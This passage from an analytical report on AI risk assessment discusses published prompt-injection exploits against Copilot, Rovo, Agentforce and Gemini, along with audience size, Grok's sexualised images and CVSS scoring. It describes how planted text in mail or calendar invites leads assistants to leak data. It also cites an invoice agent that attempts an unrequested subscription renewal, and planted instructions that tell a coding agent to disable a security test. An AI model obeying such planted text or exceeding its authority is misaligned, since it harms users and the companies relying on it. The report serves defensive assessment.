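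The calendar tool that supplied the malicious text could not control the boiler, but the text influenced Gemini, which could call a second tool to control it.

Google received the report on 22 February 2025. It added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better filters for planted instructions. These changes left the connections in place but made them harder to misuse. By the researchers' own scoring, 73% of the threats they analysed posed a high or critical risk to users before the changes, which could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

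In its statement, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", an odd word for attacks that the researchers carried out on working products. Google may have meant that criminals hadn't used them. According to DIGIT, the company said it had not seen such attacks in the wild.

### Does the harm follow the connections?

The table sets out the seven cases. "Way out" means the route by which data could leave.

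| Exploit and product | What the user did | What was within reach | Way out | Known abuse | What the maker changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked Copilot a question; no click | Mail, files and chats that Copilot had retrieved | Image request passed on by a trusted service | None, according to Microsoft | Fixed its servers by June 2025 and restricted links and images |
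| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | One click | Name, location, chat history, memory | Copilot's web requests | None known | Fixed in January 2026 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | One click | Mail, calendar and files the user could open | Image request passed on by a trusted service | None known to Microsoft | Fixed its servers by June 2026 |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal with connectors | One click | Connected mail, files and calendar; chat history; memory | Copilot's web requests | None known to Microsoft or Varonis | Fixed in August 2026 |
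| RovoBlast, Atlassian Rovo | One click | Jira, Confluence, Bitbucket and connected services | Built-in research agent | None publicly confirmed | Fixed by August 2026 |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Had the agent process an enquiry; no click | Customer and sales records | Request to an address on an outdated approved list | Not stated; Noma advised checking old enquiries | Restricted where agents can send output, September 2025 |
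| Calendar invitations, Gemini | Asked about events, mail or files | Calendar, email subjects, home devices, phone apps | Browser or video call | None seen, according to Google | Added confirmations, link checks and filters |

In every row, what the attacker could reach matches what the assistant could reach. This is partly true by definition, because a hijacked assistant can't read a mailbox it has no access to. But the cases also show that safeguards didn't reliably limit attackers to a small part of the assistant's access. The makers had placed filters, link checks and lists of approved sites between the planted text and the data, yet in tests researchers often got enough through to do real damage.

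This makes it reasonable to start from the worst case that David C recommends assuming, in which an attacker can use the model's tools directly. That case is an upper limit, though. EchoLeak gave access only to what Copilot had already brought into the conversation, and SearchLeak's published example took one title. An assessor can lower the estimate for a particular route, but should have evidence about that route first.

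The route by which data can leave is much harder to predict from a list of connections. The enterprise Copilot had no tool for sending data to strangers, and an inventory might well have recorded it as having no outbound path. Yet with both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, attackers could get data out through Microsoft services that the page was allowed to contact, a different one in each case. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak a year before SearchLeak came to light. Willison's lethal trifecta still describes both attacks. Willison (2025) applied it to EchoLeak, which he called a variant of a pattern already seen in a dozen products. But the ability to communicate externally can come from the browser window around the assistant rather than from any of its tools.

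Official severity scores don't rank the cases by what each assistant was connected to. On the standard scale from 0 to 10, SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* lists EchoLeak at 9.3, while Microsoft scored SearchLeak at 6.5, although both attacks could expose company mail and files. Microsoft scored CoSnitch higher than SearchLeak, at 8.8, even though CoSnitch affected the consumer product.

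### Which exploits get published

The seven cases are a small sample and not fully independent, since Varonis found four of them and four affected a version of Copilot. If Varonis tends to look for one kind of flaw, or Microsoft tends to make one kind of mistake, that kind will seem more common than it is.

Researchers also choose their targets, and a popular assistant with access to company mail brings them more attention and perhaps a larger reward. Aim spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot functioned, and it probably wouldn't have spent that long on a simple chatbot without access to private data. Aim and Varonis also sell products that protect against such attacks, which gives them a reason to pick dramatic examples and describe the worst that could happen, though it doesn't make their findings wrong.

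Suppose researchers could hijack one in ten assistants, whether or not the assistants were connected to anything. If researchers studied only assistants connected to private data, every published exploit would involve private data, and a reader might wrongly conclude that connecting an assistant makes it easier to hijack. To learn how often assistants fail, an assessor would also need to know which products researchers tested without finding an exploit, and researchers rarely publish those results.

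This problem matters less when comparing harm, which depends on what an attacker can do after hijacking an assistant. The Gemini study varied that within one set of attacks. Reprompt also helps, because Varonis published it even though the assistant had no connectors and the data was fairly modest.

Makers also decide what to disclose. Most of these products run on the maker's servers, so the maker can fix a flaw without customers noticing. Microsoft says it publishes advisories for such flaws to be transparent, since customers don't need to do anything. Another of its 2026 advisories has the same title as SearchLeak's but covers a different flaw in the same product. The named exploits are only some of the flaws Microsoft has recorded, and a maker that publishes nothing may have had just as many.

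The cases are also hard to compare because the assistants used different models, which their makers updated during the period. Ravia says that Copilot was using OpenAI's GPT-4 when Aim studied it, and argues that the model's skill made the attack easier because it could follow complicated instructions from an attacker as well as from a user. In Anthropic's desktop tests, changing only the model altered the attack success rate about 15-fold. The cases therefore can't show how much of each product's weakness came from the model and how much from the software around it.

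### No known abuse

All seven cases are demonstrations by researchers, and none is known to have harmed a customer. The makers' statements on this deserve some weight because makers can search their own server logs. But such statements usually mean that the maker looked and found nothing, and some of these attacks would be hard to spot. Varonis says that the web request in CoSnitch looked to a company's security tools like any other page request from Copilot.

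Attackers also had months to exploit these flaws. Reprompt remained open for about five months after Varonis reported it, and CoSnitch for eight. Microsoft's advisory for CoSnitch credits three people, one from Varonis, one from Microsoft and one with no company listed. If they found it separately, a criminal looking for such flaws could have found it too. Noma advised Agentforce customers to search their old enquiries for suspicious instructions, which suggests it couldn't rule out earlier attacks.

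A less worrying explanation for the lack of known victims is that criminals have easier ways to steal the same data. The thieves who took Salesforce records through Drift in 2025 used stolen tokens and didn't need to fool a model. Prompt injection may become more attractive as companies protect their tokens better and connect their assistants to more systems. Until someone reports a reasonable number of real attacks, an assessor can learn from published exploits what a hijacked assistant might expose, but almost nothing about how likely a particular company is to suffer such an attack.

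## Counting who uses the assistant and who is exposed

A dozen clerks might use the furniture retailer's agent, but the case system it reads may hold the names and addresses of 40,000 customers. An assessor who counted only the users would miss nearly everyone a leak could hurt.

The same flaw does more harm when more people encounter it, when those people are more vulnerable, or when it also affects people who never chose to use the product. Official severity scores don't include the number of users, so the assessor has to find it separately.

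### A small share of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Decoder, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week. A company with 10,000 similar weekly users of the same chatbot would expect about 15 of them to have such conversations each week.

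A firm with 200 similar users would expect 0.3 such people a week, which means about a one-in-four chance that at least one user has such a conversation in a given week. The firm's assessor can't ignore that possibility, but can plan for it with much less effort than OpenAI needs. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would overstate the number of people affected in a year, because some of them will have such conversations in more than one week.

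The 1.2 million people would be exposed to any flaw in ChatGPT, but many of them presumably got a sensible reply. Estimating how many got a bad one requires the failure rate in those conversations, which OpenAI didn't publish. It did report that an update to its GPT-5 model cut undesired replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, 91% of the new version's replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 77%, but OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent normal traffic. The standard itself is somewhat imprecise, since the clinicians who rated replies on mental health agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

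If 1% of these people received a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people a week across ChatGPT, but only about one every seven weeks at the company with 10,000 users. Each user's risk is the same in both cases, but the total differs, and so does the time it would take anyone to notice. The smaller company could go a month without a failure and conclude that it had no problem.

The 0.15% is uncertain because OpenAI was trying to detect something rare. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 users, 100 really show signs of suicidal planning. A detector finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 70 of the other 99,900. It has flagged 150 people, or 0.15%, although the true share is 0.10% and nearly half of those flagged are false alarms. OpenAI describes the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms in its own measurements. It says the estimates may change materially as its definitions, its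 methods and its users' behaviour change, and that later figures may not be comparable. The 0.15% is a starting point that is now more than a year old. At a billion weekly users, it would mean 1.5 million people if the share had stayed the same.

OpenAI's percentage also applies only to ChatGPT users as a whole. The share of users in crisis would probably be lower for a tax program built on the same model, and much higher for a bereavement charity. If 5% of the charity's 10,000 users were at risk, that would be 500 people, but an assessor using OpenAI's percentage would estimate only 15.

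Even with one product and one country, the share can change within weeks. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, were specifically about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share of conversations that touched on politics in any way rose proportionally much less, from about 5.75% to about 10%. A flaw in Claude's answers about voting would therefore have come up roughly ten times as often per conversation on Election Day as in the earlier week, and a voter sent to the wrong place that day would have had only hours to find out.

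### A chatbot inside a teddy bear

Toys with built-in chatbots provide the most vivid example of vulnerability. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the American consumer organisation Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), describes tests of four such toys (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The toys were for children between 3 and 12, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear sold by the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*.

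Kumma gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and told researchers where to find knives. It also discussed sexually explicit subjects in depth, in some conversations lasting more than ten minutes, according to Combs (2025).

When an adult asks a chatbot how to strike a match, the answer is harmless, and a test of the model would reasonably count it as correct. The same answer is dangerous when a teddy bear gives it to a four-year-old, who can't judge the risk and may well trust the bear. The sexual conversations are a less clear example, since many companies wouldn't want their chatbots to have them with adults either.

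OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies after PIRG reported the problem, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Steps In After FoloToy's AI Teddy Bear Talks Inappropriate Sexual Topics* adds that the suspension cut off the company's access to GPT-4o. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear, Kumma, carried out an internal safety audit and made changes. By December Kumma was back on sale, and PIRG found that it no longer explained matches or sexual kinks, as *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports. OpenAI didn't disclose the terms of the suspension.

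PIRG's researchers had these conversations themselves, so the tests show what the bear could say but not how often children heard it. Kumma may have reached very few children. A count of users would have ranked it far below ChatGPT, even though Kumma's users were much less able to deal with a bad answer.

Adults can be vulnerable too, sometimes only while asking a single question. Anthropic found that most people who asked about the midterms wanted information, but that they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. A voter who knows nothing about the candidates would have difficulty noticing that the chatbot is wrong about one of them.

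### People in other people's photographs

The harm from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, fell largely on people who hadn't asked it for anything. Users can ask Grok's public account on the social media platform X to alter an image. In late December 2025, huge numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly.

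Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (The New York Times), counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. They trace the surge in interest to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Output seems to have risen 14-fold mostly because far more people learned what Grok would do and asked for it.

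The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, separately estimated how many of the images were sexual:

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images analysed | 525,000 posted on 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
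| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The Times and the Center both used AI to classify the images, and the Times checked a selection by hand. The Center counted more kinds of people over a slightly longer period, which explains some of the gap. Its definition also included anyone in revealing clothing such as swimwear, so a fairly tame beach picture could count.

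The figure for children is the most serious and the least precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to a total of more than 23,000. Each image in the sample represents about 230 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes "at least 23,000", which treats the middle of the range as the minimum.

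The Center also cautioned that it had not examined the original photos or the prompts, or established whether there was consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some people in the pictures may have asked for them, as Musk did. The OECD's incident entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), nevertheless calls all three million non-consensual. Neither estimate gives the number of people depicted, which an assessor would most want to know, because many of the images could show the same person.

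Even so, the scale was new. Conger and colleagues point out that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Software for undressing people in photographs already existed too. But on X, Grok had access to an enormous supply of other people's photographs and posted the results where victims' friends and colleagues might see them. Users gave the harmful instructions themselves, so nobody had to hijack Grok, and no private data leaked.

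X first responded by warning users at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 8 January it limited image creation on X to people who paid for certain features, which cut the number of images significantly. The following week it said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then mostly ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

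These limits didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still generate sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also mentions reports that the app was still undressing real people. Fewer people see a private image at first, but the person in it can't know it exists, and its maker can post it later. An assessor would need a separate entry for each route.

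Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The images had spread in days, but Ofcom (2026) published a further update on its Grok investigation on 14 October, nine months after opening it. The European Commission is also investigating, and an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced those it already had.

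### Wrong answers about voting

Some failures mislead everyone who encounters them in much the same way, and a test from the 2026 midterms found many of them. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, summarise a study that put questions from popular Google searches to seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on some stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

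Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner report that about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions contained wrong or old information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Error rates like these can depend on how a tester reaches each service. A developer interface may lack safeguards that the same company's consumer website has. Earlier tests of browser agents showed how much that can matter. An assessor should repeat some of the questions in the product that voters use. If the answers there are just as bad, the website's safeguards do little to improve answers to these questions, and moving voters from one interface to the other won't help them.

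One of Claude's safeguards is to look things up. Earlier in the year, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of its test questions about the midterms. Searching makes an answer more current, but also makes it depend on whatever the search finds. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. The chatbots often made mistakes because they cited inaccurate websites that appeared to have been written with AI's help. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to receive trusted election data, but ChatGPT still listed a Missouri Senate race that didn't exist.

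*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported in September that a different study had found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated. That figure counts omissions as well as errors, so it isn't directly comparable with the 13.9%.

In the October test, the audience did affect the results in one way. The researchers also asked four of their questions in Spanish, for races in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. On voting, 32% of the Spanish attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English, a gap that an average over all users would hide. A refusal is less harmful than a wrong date, because the voter at least knows to look elsewhere. But only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish, so looking elsewhere may not have been easy.

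### Is it the people, or the product?

A sceptic could say that these problems come from faulty models and products rather than from the populations involved. FoloToy put a chatbot in a toy without adequate safeguards, xAI built a tool that undressed strangers in images on request, and several chatbots had the wrong dates. On this view, companies should repair the model or the product, and then it won't matter much who uses it.

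This is mostly right for the voting errors. A wrong deadline is wrong for everyone who reads it, and the large differences between services suggest that some companies had done a better job. The number of voters who ask affects how many are misled, but it doesn't make the answer worse.

The objection is also right about part of the Grok case, because producing sexual images of children is unacceptable whoever the users are. But it doesn't explain the 14-fold rise in images. Grok could evidently alter photographs before Musk's posts, and the number of people it harmed depended heavily on how many users asked it to. X's first restriction worked by reducing the number of users who could ask. Limiting who can use a feature is a safeguard, though a crude one if anyone willing to pay can still use it.

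The objection is weakest for the toy. It is fine for a model to explain matches to adults, and removing that ability would make it slightly worse for nearly everyone. Kumma, the bear, needed a safeguard that an ordinary chatbot doesn't, and the only way to know this was to ask who would be listening. FoloToy's choices still mattered. Combs reports that Kumma had very few guardrails, and PIRG's later tests found that toy makers' protections against unsuitable talk varied in effectiveness, so two toys for children of the same age could carry quite different risks.

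In none of these cases did only the users differ. Kumma had different software and instructions as well as a different audience, and the users who arrived in the Grok surge may have wanted worse things than earlier users did. The Spanish questions come closest to a fair comparison, but they test the effect of the question's language more than the effect of who is asking. This evidence therefore isn't enough to estimate how much harm to add for a vulnerable audience. The effect of the number of users can be estimated without an experiment, because twice as many similar users will meet the same flaw about twice as often.

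A better model can offset the added risk of a larger audience. If OpenAI cuts harmful replies by 65%, it prevents as much harm as it would by cutting the number of people at risk by 65%, provided the remaining harmful replies are no worse. A toy maker has fewer options of this kind because its products are for children.

For the mailbox assistant, an assessor should record how many employees use it, whose messages are in the mailbox, and whether a leak would be especially harmful to any of these people, such as patients or job applicants who haven't told their current employer. Laws that apply only above a certain number of users may never cover such a product, and probably would not have covered Kumma.

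## Estimating how much harm one failure can do

An assessor may know what the mailbox assistant can reach, how often attackers might hijack it and whose messages it holds, but must still estimate how bad one hijacking would be. "It could leak contracts" is too vague to compare with "it could overpay a supplier". Security teams either describe the worst result in words or score it from 0 to 10.

### The worst an agent can complete alone

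OpenAI's enterprise guide takes the first approach. It uses "blast radius" for the harm still possible with controls in place, and "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required.

The furniture retailer's agent can open the cases of 40,000 customers, so all of them are within its reachable surface. If the case system limits the agent to 50 cases per run, the blast radius of one hijacked run is the data of 50 customers, plus any trouble from bad drafts. The maximum completed effect is sending all 50 addresses to a stranger's website, because no clerk sees the agent's requests for web pages. An abusive reply to a customer doesn't count, because a clerk has to approve it first. An attacker who hijacks ten runs could still collect 500 addresses.

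The guide's example of an invoice agent that tried to renew a document-signing subscription shows why a spending limit isn't enough to bound the harm. OpenAI compares the agent with an employee and conventional software doing the same job. The employee recognises the renewal as a new commitment and asks someone senior. The software stops because a renewal doesn't match its rules. The agent may infer that renewing would help it process invoices, and attempt the payment.

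Suppose an agent may pay up to $1,000 at a time, and it signs a three-year contract for a subscription that costs $400 a month. The first payment is within the limit, but the contract commits the company to $14,400. An assessor who recorded only "can pay up to $1,000" would underestimate how much money the agent could lose the company. Repetition causes the same problem. If the agent got stuck in a loop and paid a $40 bill a thousand times, it would spend $40,000, even though each payment was within the limit.

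An approval step limits only what comes after it. When the retailer's agent drafts a reply, it has already opened the customer's case, and the contents are in its context window. They may also be in the retailer's logs and with the company that runs the model. If the agent fetched a malicious web page before it finished the draft, it may also have sent the customer's address to an attacker. The clerk then sees a polite message about a missing table leg and approves it, but rejecting it wouldn't have undone the leak. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both what an agent can read and what it can send.

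The definition also assumes that the approver actually makes a decision. A clerk who approves 300 replies a day may stop reading them, and the boundary then prevents very little. OpenAI allows a second AI model to flag doubtful actions, but says such advice should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. An assessor could reasonably record both the worst outcome if the approver is paying attention and the worst if the approver isn't.

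OpenAI would rate an incident's severity on the same two quantities, by asking what changed, what remains active and whether other deployments are exposed. In its example, a coding agent reads planted instructions to install unapproved software and disable a security test. If the repository's rules block both changes, the agent has wasted some time and may have proposed something harmful, but nothing has reached production. Stopping an agent may not end the incident, because a token it has already passed to another service can keep working.

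The terms in OpenAI's guide have no common unit. "50 addresses" and "a contract worth $14,400" are each clear enough, but the guide gives no way to rank them.

### Working out EchoLeak's 9.3

Companies that disclose software flaws usually score them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an association of security incident teams, maintains the system. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the base score reflects a flaw's constant characteristics and assumes the reasonable worst case across the places where people use the software.

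EchoLeak, the attack that could leak company data from Copilot after a single email, has a published score of 9.3. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) lists the eight ratings behind it, and the standard gives seven of them a numerical weight:

| Rating | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AV:N | The attacker can work over a network | 0.85 |
| AC:L | The attack needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
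| PR:N | The attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| UI:N | Nobody else has to do anything | 0.85 |
| S:C | The effect crosses a security boundary | Selects the formula |
| C:H | Serious loss of confidentiality | 0.56 |
| I:L | Limited power to alter data | 0.22 |
| A:N | No loss of service | 0 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the official formula. It has one part for how easy the attack is and another for its impact:

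- Ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568
- Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717
- Score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.29, which the rules round up to 9.3

When the effect stays within one security boundary, the impact is simply 6.42 times the combined loss, and the factor of 1.08 disappears. Changing a rating or two at a time shows how much each judgement matters:

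| Case | Changed ratings | Ease of attack | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | None | 3.887 | 4.717 | 9.3 |
| Only low-value data is exposed | C:L | 3.887 | 2.727 | 7.2 |
| The effect stays within one boundary | S:U | 3.887 | 4.217 | 8.2 |
| One boundary, and no power to alter data | S:U, I:N | 3.887 | 3.595 | 7.5 |
| The employee's question to Copilot counts as taking part | UI:R | 2.835 | 4.717 | 8.2 |

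The second row is as close as the base score gets to describing a Copilot with access to little worth stealing. Its score of 7.2 still counts as "high" on the standard's scale, because the attack is just as easy to carry out whatever it exposes.

The fourth row appears to be the assessment in the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives the database's score as 7.5. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) has the same score and ratings, although its headline figure is still 9.3. Enginsight's *CVE-2025-32711*, however, attributes 9.3 to NIST. The copies may date from different times. Aqua Security's was last modified in February 2026, so NIST may have rescored the flaw.

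If the database's score was 7.5, its analysts agreed with Microsoft that the data was sensitive and the attack easy, but disagreed about whether the attack could alter anything and whether it crossed a boundary between systems. The boundary is hard to judge for an AI assistant. An analyst could treat Copilot and the mailbox as separate systems, so that a flaw in Copilot that exposes mail has spread beyond Copilot. But Copilot reads mail with the employee's own permission, as Microsoft designed it to, so the two could also count as a single system. The standard allows only a yes or a no, and with EchoLeak's original ratings, that choice changes the score by more than a full point.

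This also helps explain why Microsoft scored SearchLeak at only 6.5, although it too could expose company mail and files. The formula gives 6.5 for an easy attack that needs one click, exposes sensitive data, alters nothing and stays within one boundary. Other combinations also give 6.5, but this one fits the published description. On that reading, the drop from 9.3 doesn't mean the data was less sensitive.

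### Adjusting the score for one company

CVSS has two optional steps after the base score. The first adjusts the score for current conditions. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft's original entry for EchoLeak also rated the exploit as unproven and the official fix as available. Those ratings lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1.

The second step is more useful to an assessor because it adjusts the score for a particular company. The company says how much confidentiality matters to it, and can change the other ratings to reflect its own controls. With everything else as published, EchoLeak would score 7.6 for the canteen supplier, which has a low need for confidentiality, and 10.0 for the law firm, which has a high need, although both would have had the same Copilot with the same flaw.

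That is a sensible way to bring the deployment into the score, but it can't distinguish much between the most severe failures. If EchoLeak had also let attackers freely alter mail, the base score would have reached the maximum of 10, and letting them delete every mailbox as well would not have raised it further.

### What the score leaves out

The formula doesn't include the number of people affected. If the eight ratings match, a flaw that exposes the mail of a ten-person firm gets the same base score as one that exposes the mail of ten million people. The omission is deliberate, as the current version of the standard, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, lists the number of customers affected, financial losses and damage to reputation among the factors outside its scope.

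CVSS scores also leave out whether the harm can be reversed. Suppose one hijacked assistant changes the dates of every meeting in a calendar, and another changes the bank details on an invoice an hour before payment. Both might get the same rating for altering data. The first company misses some meetings and restores a backup, while the second may never get its money back. The latest version of CVSS has an optional entry for how well a system recovers, but it doesn't affect the score. The entry also concerns restoring a service, which can't restore privacy after somebody has read a private letter.

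For agents, the most important thing CVSS leaves out is the harm tools can do in combination. CVSS scores vulnerabilities, and analysts can score several together if an attacker would use them in sequence. But the retailer's case-reading tool and page-fetching tool both work as intended, so neither has a vulnerability to score, even though together they can send a customer's address to a stranger.

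Access can also lead to more access. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, defines the blast radius of a compromised agent by what its identity can access next. Van Tuyl, who works for SpecterOps, a firm that companies hire to attack their systems, gives the Salesloft Drift theft as an example. The support cases in that theft held keys to other services, so an assessor who considered only the access to support cases would have underestimated the harm considerably.

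Deciding where to stop following a chain is hard, because almost everything in a company eventually connects to everything else. With enough steps, a chain could lead from a calendar bot to the firm's bankruptcy. Van Tuyl recommends mapping the paths from one system to the next but gives no rule for when to stop. A practical rule would be to follow credentials and permissions that exist today and leave out any step that needs an undiscovered flaw. This would still miss some attacks, including those that begin with such a flaw.

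### Scores designed for AI

Two organisations have tried to account more directly for the product and what it can access. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, released a draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System in 2025. It starts with a flaw's CVSS score and adds ten factors that describe the agent, including how independently it acts, which tools it controls and whether it keeps a memory. An assessor gives each factor 0, 0.5 or 1. The final score is the average of their total and the CVSS score, adjusted for how likely attacks are.

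Averaging the CVSS and agent-factor scores can make a flaw seem less serious when it is in a moderately independent agent. For example, if EchoLeak scored 9.3 on CVSS and Copilot scored 5 out of 10 on the agent factors, the average would be 7.15. The ten agent factors also don't include the number of people exposed.

When Google launched its bug bounty for AI products in October 2025, the reward it offered outsiders for reporting a flaw depended on both the kind of harm and the product. The highest basic reward, $20,000, was for making one of Google's most important products, such as Search or Gmail, take a harmful action without the user's consent. The same kind of attack on a minor product earned less. Google excluded reports that someone had merely talked a model into producing bad text. The reward is a single number like a CVSS score, but it rises with the importance of the product, which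 roughly stands in for the number of users. Because Google chose the amounts, they also reflect what it wants researchers to look for, as well as how much harm a flaw could do.

### Objections to using numbers

CVSS allows 2,592 combinations of base ratings and turns each into one of at most 101 scores. Very different flaws therefore get the same score, and readers can't tell from the score alone what went wrong. In the EchoLeak table, an attack confined to one system scores 8.2, and so does an attack that crosses a boundary but needs the employee to take part.

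The decimal place also makes the score look more exact than the judgements behind it. One rater gave EchoLeak 9.3 ("critical") and another gave it 7.5 ("high"). A company that deals with critical flaws first would prioritise it only under the first rating.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA sorts flaws into categories instead of giving them numbers, but this doesn't remove the disagreement. In its entry of 11 June 2025, which Genevois Informatique reproduces, CISA rated EchoLeak's technical impact "partial". By 14 June the rating was "total", according to GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, although EchoLeak itself hadn't changed.

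The formula also multiplies by 7.52 and raises a number to the fifteenth power, and nothing about email or databases explains these constants. NIST (2022) tested the equation against the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS and found a close, though imperfect, match. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it means the score summarises what security experts think about software flaws, and nobody derived it from records of the harm those flaws caused.

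SecurityWeek reports that specialists in healthcare and industrial systems have long considered CVSS scores misleading because they omit factors specific to those settings. To address this, version 3.1 lets an industry add its own ratings alongside the official ones. AI developers could do the same, for example with a rating for what an assistant can do without approval.

Scores are still useful because a large company may learn of thousands of flaws a year and can't write an essay about each. The string of ratings is also easier to challenge than a paragraph of prose, since anyone who thinks EchoLeak stayed within one boundary can change one letter and see how the score changes. An assessor can keep that advantage by recording the ratings with the score, and can then add the worst completed outcome, the number of people affected and any harm that nobody could undo. For financial losses,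 a range such as "$10,000 to $50,000" usually shows the uncertainty better than a score, and a manager can compare it with the cost of a safeguard.

### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with help from an internal AI tool. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

Binance published an incident report on 3 November. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool found through a search engine. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already identified the engineer's role and colleagues.

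In September they posed as a company that didn't exist and approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with a supposed chief executive, they sent the engineer a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. Within four minutes they had drained 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five wallets, and they moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

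Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted on 30 October, said the company had found no sign that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys. The attackers seem instead to have made Binance's own service approve the withdrawals. This resembles the case of Hardy's compiler, which overwrote a file that the user did not have permission to change.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element in the hack was the use of the victim's own AI tool (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The other elements were a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an "over-broad deployment permission". Segal said, "None of it required a model." Segal sells a product that looks for suspicious activity on video calls, so has some interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but the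 published sequence of events supports Segal's description.

Neither Constantin nor Segal describes a flaw in the model. The tool may have worked as Binance intended, responding to someone who appeared to be an authorised engineer. In that case there was no AI vulnerability to score, and a test of the model's resistance to prompt injection might have found nothing wrong. It isn't clear what the tool was connected to or what the attackers asked of it.

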